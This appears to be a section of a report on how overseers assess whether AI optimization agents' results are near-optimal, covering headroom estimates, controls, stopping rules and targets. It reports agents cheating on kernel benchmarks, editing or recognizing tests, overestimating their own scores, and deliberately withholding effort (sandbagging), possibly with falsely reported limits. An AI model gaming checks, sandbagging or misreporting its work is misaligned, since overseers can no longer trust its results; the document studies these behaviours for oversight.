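Repeated runs of the same model tend to miss the same improvements, so an overseer learns more from searches that work differently. The easiest option is to give the original code to a model from another developer, without the first agent's notes. If the second result is much better, the first could have been improved. If both models end with the same design, that is somewhat stronger evidence that the design is near the optimum than agreement between two runs of one model, though both models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and code.

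The overlap between two models' ideas can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and then checking how many in a second catch are marked. Suppose one model finds eight useful changes and another finds six, including four of the same ones. The second model found half of the first model's changes, so we might guess that it found half of all the useful changes. That would make 12 in total, of which the two models have found ten. Shared training makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low, and the estimate leaves out any change that neither model could think of.

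Open contests bring in people and agents with a wider range of ideas. On Hume's task, outsiders have cut almost 30% from the best count Anthropic had published when it opened the challenge. But entrants can read and copy each other's published work, so a hundred similar entries don't show that a hundred independent attempts failed to do better.

### Simple searches as controls

A random search or a standard tuning program is a useful control because it has none of a language model's tendencies. In InferenceBench, for example, an automatic search over a server's settings beat the best agent, which proved that the agent's result could be improved.

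A simple control can also do much worse than an agent. On Hume's task, Qu and colleagues' run of OpenEvolve ended at about twice the cycle count of a single agent using the same model, despite making more than six times as many attempts. A tuning program can work well when someone has already listed the useful settings, but this task required restructuring the code being optimized. Beating a control therefore shows only that a better result than the control's was possible.

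*SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) compared language models with a numerical optimizer on equal budgets. Each had one simulated year to find the most profitable policy for running a greenhouse with four compartments. A policy consisted of six settings, such as day temperature and hours of extra light. Each crop took 180 days, so there was time for about two rounds of planting. At the end, each agent recommended one policy, and the researchers calculated that policy's profit in three years of weather the agent hadn't seen.

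The numerical method was a form of Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. The table shows average profits over 48 sites.

| Method | Euros per square meter |
|---|---|
| Numerical optimizer | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.62 |
| Standard grower's setting, no experiments | 29.34 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.02 |

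The language models were low-cost, so the ranking may not hold for the strongest agents. Ding and Feng acknowledge that the optimizer also had an advantage. It started from the standard grower's setting, which the language models didn't know, and used a statistical model fitted in advance to 788 simulated crops. In a pilot on eight other sites, an ordinary Bayesian optimizer without that help had scored 7.30 euros below the grower's setting. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of prior knowledge than for simple search. But the optimizer also gained more from its experiments, improving on its starting point by 4.28 euros, compared with 1.27 to 2.65 euros for the language models.

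A faulty control in the study would have led an overseer to greatly underestimate the headroom in GLM's policies. An early version of the optimizer received some of its inputs in the wrong order and averaged only 31.10 euros. Its lead over GLM was 1.43 euros, which wasn't statistically significant. After the correction, the lead was 3.99 euros.

Ding and Feng also describe a study by Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) in which language models searched for useful gene perturbations and molecules. The models did worse than classical methods and barely responded to the results of their experiments.

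### Measuring the error in a best known result

To find out how much better the greenhouse policies could be, Ding and Feng ran a longer numerical search on eight of the sites. The best policies it found earned an average of 7.56 euros more than the grower's setting. They then repeated two of the searches. The results differed from the first runs by 1.63 and 2.05 euros, whereas a perfect search would have found equally good policies both times.

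That is about a fifth to a quarter of the estimated headroom, which is enough to change how we judge a result. On these eight sites, the numerical optimizer gained 4.83 euros over the grower's setting, or 64% of the estimated headroom of 7.56 euros. If the best achievable gain were 2 euros higher, the optimizer would have achieved 51% of it.

An overseer can easily copy this check by taking the search that produced the best known result and rerunning it from a different starting point. If the two results differ a lot, at least one is far from the optimum. Close agreement is less informative, because both searches may have missed the same better solution.

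### When the best of many candidates is only the luckiest

The main risk discussed so far is underestimating headroom, but noise can also cause overestimates, as when the best score among 50 equally accurate models looked like a gain of two points.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, measured this effect with simulated robots. At selected moments in a task, they had a model propose 16 movements. They tried each one from the same starting point and let the robot finish the task, which involved further random choices. Counting only the best outcome suggested that a perfect choice of movement would raise the success rate by 10.2 percentage points.

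They then ran each movement four times, chose the one that did best across three of the runs, and scored it on the fourth. The gain fell to 0.9 points. Most of the differences between movements had come from luck later in the task.

The second figure may be too low, because three runs aren't enough to identify the best movement reliably. On another benchmark, Gao and colleagues used 17 runs per movement to calculate lower and upper bounds. For one model, between 24% and 52% of the apparent headroom was real.

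More varied proposals created much more real headroom. The model's own 16 movements were nearly identical, and the robot's hand typically ended within a few millimeters of the same place. When the researchers shifted the movement in different directions, 67% to 95% of the apparent headroom remained on the fresh run.

Giummarra and colleagues give a formula for the same bias in agents that rewrite prompts. If *k* candidates are no better than the original and the agent tests each on the same *n* questions, the best will appear to gain about

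(*σ* / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

where *σ* is how much the difference between the candidate's and the original's scores varies from question to question. In one of their tests, 20 candidates competed on 50 questions with *σ* = 0.24, which gives an expected false gain of 8.3 points. This is a rough figure, and their simulation put the typical false gain at 6.2. The winner had gained 6.0 points, but only 0.4 remained on new questions. In another test, three candidates competed on 100 questions and the expected false gain was 3.4 points. The winner again gained 6.0, and this time most of the gain carried over to new questions.

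The same bias affects kernel timings when the differences between candidates are small. An overseer should time the winner again and use only the new measurement. The overseer should take the same care with the extreme-value method, because one lucky timing lowers both the best result and the estimated optimum.

### Headroom depends on what the agent may know and do

Even a perfect search would give different answers under different rules. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, shows this with a simulated stock market that switches between three hidden states: rising, stagnant and in crisis. Because the market is artificial, Alzahrani could calculate what an investor who always knew the state would earn. The table shows Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return by its volatility.

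| What the investor may do | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Keep the best fixed mix of two portfolios, without knowing the state | 0.78 |
| Know the state and switch between the two portfolios | 0.84 |
| Know the state and choose separate investments for each one | 1.06 |
| Follow the best sequence of investments, chosen in hindsight | 1.28 |

When the investor could choose between only two portfolios, knowing the state added 0.07 to the Sharpe ratio, with a margin of error of 0.08. With separate investments for each state, the same knowledge added 0.28. An overseer who tested only the two-portfolio rule might have concluded that better predictions of the market were worthless. These figures come from one artificial market, but any test that restricts what an agent can do with better information can understate the value of that information.

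Kernel agents face similar restrictions. A kernel that can't be improved by changing its settings may still have plenty of headroom if the agent can also change the algorithm or combine the kernel with the next one. Ursekar and colleagues forbid their coding agents to switch to a stronger language model, since that would be an easy way to improve the score, so their optimum is the best program for a given model.

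The best sequence chosen in hindsight is a valid limit, but no investor could follow it without knowing the future. SlowLab's best known policies have a milder form of this problem. They came from an offline search in the simulator, while an agent has one year and about two rounds of crops to learn about its site. Part of the 7.56 euros may therefore be out of reach for any agent, even though the greenhouse could earn it.

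## Deciding whether to accept the result or keep searching

Once the overseer has fixed the rules of the task, they can reach a first verdict using a limit, a best known result and a tolerance they choose. With a tolerance of 10%, a result may take up to 10% longer than the optimum.

| Result's runtime | Verdict |
|---|---|
| At most 1.1 × the limit | Accept |
| More than 1.1 × the best known runtime | Reject |
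| Anything else | Undecided, so narrow the interval |

The rule works because the optimum lies between the limit and the best known runtime.

Suppose an agent cuts a kernel's runtime from 1.00 millisecond to 0.20, a fivefold speedup. The best known kernel takes 0.15 milliseconds, and no kernel can take less than 0.06. The agent's kernel therefore takes between 0.20 / 0.15 = 1.33 and 0.20 / 0.06 = 3.33 times as long as the optimum, and it fails the test for acceptance.

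| What changes | Distance from the optimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.33 to 3.33 | Reject |
| The baseline took 10 ms, so the speedup is 50 | 1.33 to 3.33 | Reject |
| The 0.15 ms kernel turns out to be incorrect | 1 to 3.33 | Undecided |
| The overseer raises the tolerance to 50% | 1.33 to 3.33 | Undecided |
| The agent reaches 0.16 ms | 1.07 to 2.67 | Undecided |
| The agent reaches 0.16 ms and a better calculation raises the limit to 0.148 ms | 1.07 to 1.08 | Accept |

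A loose limit can leave the overseer unable to decide whether to accept a good result, but it can't cause a wrong rejection. A rejected kernel may still be worth using for now, but if the overseer has the code for the 0.15-millisecond kernel, using that one makes more sense.

The rule assumes that the result is valid, but a runtime above the limit doesn't prove that it is. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) flagged any kernel more than 10% faster than its hardware limit. This check caught few of the cheating kernels, because most of them were too slow to beat the limit.

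### How long to keep searching

To settle an undecided result, the overseer needs either a faster program or a higher limit. A theorem of Shu's shows that the two can be combined. If a result is the best of all the candidates a search could reach, the overseer needs a limit only for the candidates the search couldn't reach. For example, an overseer could time every setting of the current algorithm and then prove that no other algorithm can beat the fastest setting.

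Usually neither step settles whether to accept the result, so the overseer has to decide when further search is no longer worthwhile. Hari and colleagues tested stopping rules on 59 KernelBench problems by replaying the logs of agents that had made 40 attempts at each. A rule could stop work on a problem only once the agent had beaten PyTorch. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2, the strongest of their three models.

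| Stop when the kernel | Tokens saved | Speedup kept |
|---|---|---|
| Is within 25% of the limit | 15% | 99.6% |
| Takes at most twice the limit | 20% | 97% |
| Takes at most four times the limit | 42% | 90% |
| Takes at most twice the limit, or hasn't improved in 16 attempts | 36% | 94% |
| Takes at most twice the limit, or hasn't improved in 4 attempts | 61% | 85% |

The last column compares each rule with what the same agent found in all 40 attempts, which may be far from the optimum. Even the fastest valid kernels from all the experiments took, on average, 1.9 times as long as the limit. A 10% tolerance around the limit would probably have left most of these problems undecided. The rules save money, but they don't show that a kernel is nearly optimal.

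The value of more searching also depends on how much there is left to gain. Zheng and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Runs that had gone longer without progress were clearly less likely to improve soon on one of their two benchmarks, but the effect was weak on the other. The length of the stall had no detectable effect on the size of the next improvement. That size depended on headroom, meaning how far the run was behind what other runs had reached. For every 10 points (out of 100) that a run was behind, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on one benchmark and 8.7 points larger on the other. In one pair of stalled runs, the run at 65 points later gained 22.7 points, while the run at 91 gained 1.0.

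Their model of the decision compares an expected gain with a cost:

continue if (chance of an improvement) × (its expected size) > cost of the next step

Suppose an hour of search has a 20% chance of finding an improvement, an improvement typically removes half the headroom, and the overseer considers an hour worthwhile if the expected gain is at least one point. The expected gain is 4 points when the headroom is 40 points, so the search should continue, but only 0.4 points when the headroom is 4 points, so it should stop. If a long stall halves the chance of an improvement, the expected gains fall to 2 and 0.2 points, and neither decision changes.

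A controller based on this idea estimated headroom from other models' scores on the task. At half the usual time budget, it scored 5.9 and 5.4 points higher than the best simple rules. When the controller used the length of the stall instead of headroom, it lost more than half of that advantage. These results also come from replayed runs, and the controller needs earlier results on the same task, which an overseer with a new problem won't have.

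The overseer should keep the best valid version rather than the last one, whatever the stopping rule. In Zheng and colleagues' replays, restarting agents and submitting the last attempt's final version scored about 8 points lower than a single run.

### What to ask the agent for

In Omokage, the AI analyst judged only 6 of 840 stops justified, five of them by Claude Opus 5.5. The analyst read each session's record and the final code, and it knew how the kernel's speed compared with the fastest solution to the same task. It could not run anything or see the researchers' hardware limits.

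The analyst accepted only certain reasons for stopping, such as a comparison with a calculated limit or an analysis of what was left to gain. Calling the result "good enough" didn't count, and neither did listing untried ideas. A reason also failed if it was wrong, for example because the agent had measured peak memory speed on data small enough to fit in the cache. Each of the four large Claude models failed in 14 to 27 of its 30 sessions because it kept searching too long after its last improvement.

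That last condition makes the label a poor test for whether to accept a result, because failed attempts are evidence that further gains are hard to find. Two analysts agreed in 91% of sessions on whether the agent had argued that nothing more could be gained, but they agreed less often on the label itself.

An overseer can ask for the same evidence without using the label:

- **The assumed bottleneck.** The agent should name what limits the kernel and give the measured rate. Zhang and colleagues considered a memory or arithmetic bottleneck plausible if the kernel reached at least half of the hardware's peak rate.
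- **A calculated limit.** The overseer should be able to repeat the calculation from the operation count, the data moved and the hardware's rates.
- **The alternatives tried.** For each one, the agent should report the expected gain, the measured gain and why it gave up.

In the example above, suppose the limit of 0.06 milliseconds is the time needed to move 480 megabytes at 8 terabytes per second. If the agent blames memory bandwidth for the kernel's 0.20 milliseconds, the overseer can calculate that the kernel moves the necessary data at only 2.4 terabytes per second, or 30% of the peak. Either memory isn't the bottleneck or the kernel moves more data than it needs to, and in both cases the agent has something to try next.

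Some agents won't provide this evidence unless asked. The large Claude models compared their measurements with a numerical limit in nearly every session, but OpenAI's models never did. Asking for a profiler's report is not a substitute for asking for this comparison. When Zhang and colleagues gave seven models profilers, agents that used the profilers sped up their kernels about as often as they slowed them down.

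An agent's estimate of how good its result is is also unreliable. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long engineering tasks and grades the results on hidden cases. All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. They were much better at telling which of their versions was best, and the version they submitted scored on average less than 2 points below their best. Telling agents to check every change against the cases they had been given did not raise their scores.

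### What happens when the agent knows the target

An overseer who has a limit or a best known result can also give it to the agent, as Hume did with Claude Opus 4.5. Farahbakhsh and colleagues include the target in the agent's instructions. After each attempt, the agent sees how far it is from the target, and it has to switch to another idea if results from the current one seem to be leveling off short of the target. Their record on Hume's task doesn't show how much of the gain came from the target.

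Hari and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They gave agents the hardware limit, the remaining distance from it, and a procedure for choosing ideas that would reduce that distance. All the agents compared below wrote kernels in a compact language that handles low-level details.

| Model | Speedup over PyTorch without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 1.69 | 2.07 |
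| GPT-5.2 | 2.85 | 2.79 |

Guidance helped the weaker models but not the strongest, although the researchers reported results from the better of two ways of giving it. The limit itself may have contributed little. When they removed the step that analyzed the limit, GPT-5-mini's speedup fell from 1.56 to 1.20. But a repeat of the full method with slightly different instructions reached only 1.22, so the drop could be variation between runs.

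Targets could also encourage reward hacking, though Hari and colleagues' data on GPT-5-mini mostly suggest the opposite. The table shows the number of cheating attempts out of about 2,360 attempts per experiment.

| Experiment | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU code | 9 | 3 |
| Ordinary GPU code, with instructions not to cheat | 1 | 11 |
| Compact language | 50 | 35 |
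| Compact language, with instructions not to cheat | 95 | 19 |

The guided agents also followed a more structured procedure, which may explain the difference. A target that no honest solution can meet is riskier. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks of this kind, and some models edited the tests or wrote code that recognized them. A demand to reach a hardware limit can have the same effect, because the optimum may be well above the limit. The best known result is a safer target because someone has already achieved it. The agent can still use the limit as information about how much improvement might remain.

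*SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between measured and real gains widened as agents took more steps. The overseer should therefore repeat the validity checks after every extension of the search.

A time budget can act as a target too. In *OWE-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when its instructions allowed eight hours instead of four, even though 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. It seems to have planned more ambitious work. But a larger budget doesn't always help. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied small models whose information source kept failing. When allowed twice as many steps, they queried the source about twice as often, but they succeeded no more often.

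### Finding the cause of a shortfall

A rejected result shows that something better exists but not why the agent missed it. The overseer can test the main explanations separately.

| Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent stopped early | Continue the run, or start another with the unused time |
| The budget was too small or badly spent | Allow more time and check how the agent uses it |
| The agent lacks the ability | Supply a hint or a strong solution, or try a stronger model |
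| The agent withheld effort | Compare its work on similar tasks where it has no reason to hold back |

Agents often stop early, but this is easy to correct. In Zheng and colleagues' replays, starting a new run whenever an agent quit and keeping the best result raised scores by 4.4 and 3.5 points. Restarting agents that were still working but had stalled did not help, because it threw away their progress. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an agent that declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. *Termination Lag* (2026) studies the opposite error, in which coding agents keep working after they have solved the problem.

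**The time budget** can be too short, or the agent can waste it. In *OWE-Bench*, one full-length run beat the better of two half-length runs by 5.7 points. But when the researchers gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, the average gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. In *InferenceBench*, two agents spent their remaining time restarting the server instead of trying new kinds of optimization, so more time alone would not have helped them much.

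**Lack of ability** is the more likely explanation when extra time and fresh starts change nothing. GLM-5.3-Flash worked for 88 hours on Omokage's 30 kernels, longer than most models, and its kernels averaged only 9% of the speed the limits allow. Sometimes the agent lacks only a piece of knowledge. When the search in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* stalled, people supplied outside references that the agents had failed to find. If a hint leads to a large gain, the agent was able to carry out the idea but hadn't found it.

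**Withheld effort**, often called sandbagging, means a model deliberately does worse than it could. Published evaluations have found that some language models do this when a high score would lead to consequences they tend to avoid, and that models can also underperform on request. Researchers designed those tests to provoke the behavior, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary optimization work.

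Knowing the upper limit on a speedup helps an overseer notice when an agent has withheld effort. An agent that could make a slow program 50 times faster may stop at 10 times and still look impressive. If the best known results all come from the same model, it may have held back equally on all of them, but a limit calculated from the hardware doesn't depend on any agent's effort. The overseer should calculate this limit independently, since an agent that withholds effort could also report a false one.

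The distance between a result and the ceiling isn't enough to show why the result fell short, because a weak agent and an unwilling one can produce the same kernel. Stronger evidence of unwillingness would be an agent that gets close to planted optima on practice tasks but stays far from them on similarly hard tasks where it has a reason to do badly. The overseer would still have to rule out luck and differences in difficulty.

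### When a poor result is good enough

A good argument against this effort is that users benefit from the time a program saves, however far the program is from perfect. If a fivefold speedup makes an application fast enough, its owner has little reason to keep searching for another 33%.

Amdahl's law shows how little a better kernel can matter. If a kernel takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

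overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a server takes 100 milliseconds to answer a request, including the time for these two kernels:

| Kernel | Time | Limit | Time / limit | Most time a better kernel could save | Largest overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 ms | 0.2 ms | 10 | 1.8 ms | 1.02 |
| Y | 60 ms | 50 ms | 1.2 | 10 ms | 1.11 |

Kernel X is much further from its limit than Y, but bringing X all the way to its limit would save no more time than cutting Y's running time by 3%. An overseer who wants a faster server should work on Y, even though Y is already within 20% of its limit.

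*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) combines the two views by weighting each kernel's closeness to its limit by the kernel's importance. If the weights are the kernels' shares of the current total time, the weighted average is the fraction of that total that would remain if every kernel reached its limit.

The limit also caps what a further search can be worth. The 0.20-millisecond kernel can be made at most 0.14 milliseconds faster. If it runs a million times a day on a processor that costs $4 an hour, even a perfect replacement would save only about $57 a year, so a $100 search would take almost two years to pay for itself. At a billion runs a day, a perfect replacement would save about $57,000 a year, and switching to the known 0.15-millisecond kernel would save about $20,000 of that. The kernel fails the 10% tolerance in both cases, but it is clearly worth replacing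 only in the second.

This argument applies when the overseer wants a faster application. An overseer who wants to know how capable an agent is, or whether it is holding back, still needs to know how far kernel X is from the optimum, even if the kernel is not worth improving further.
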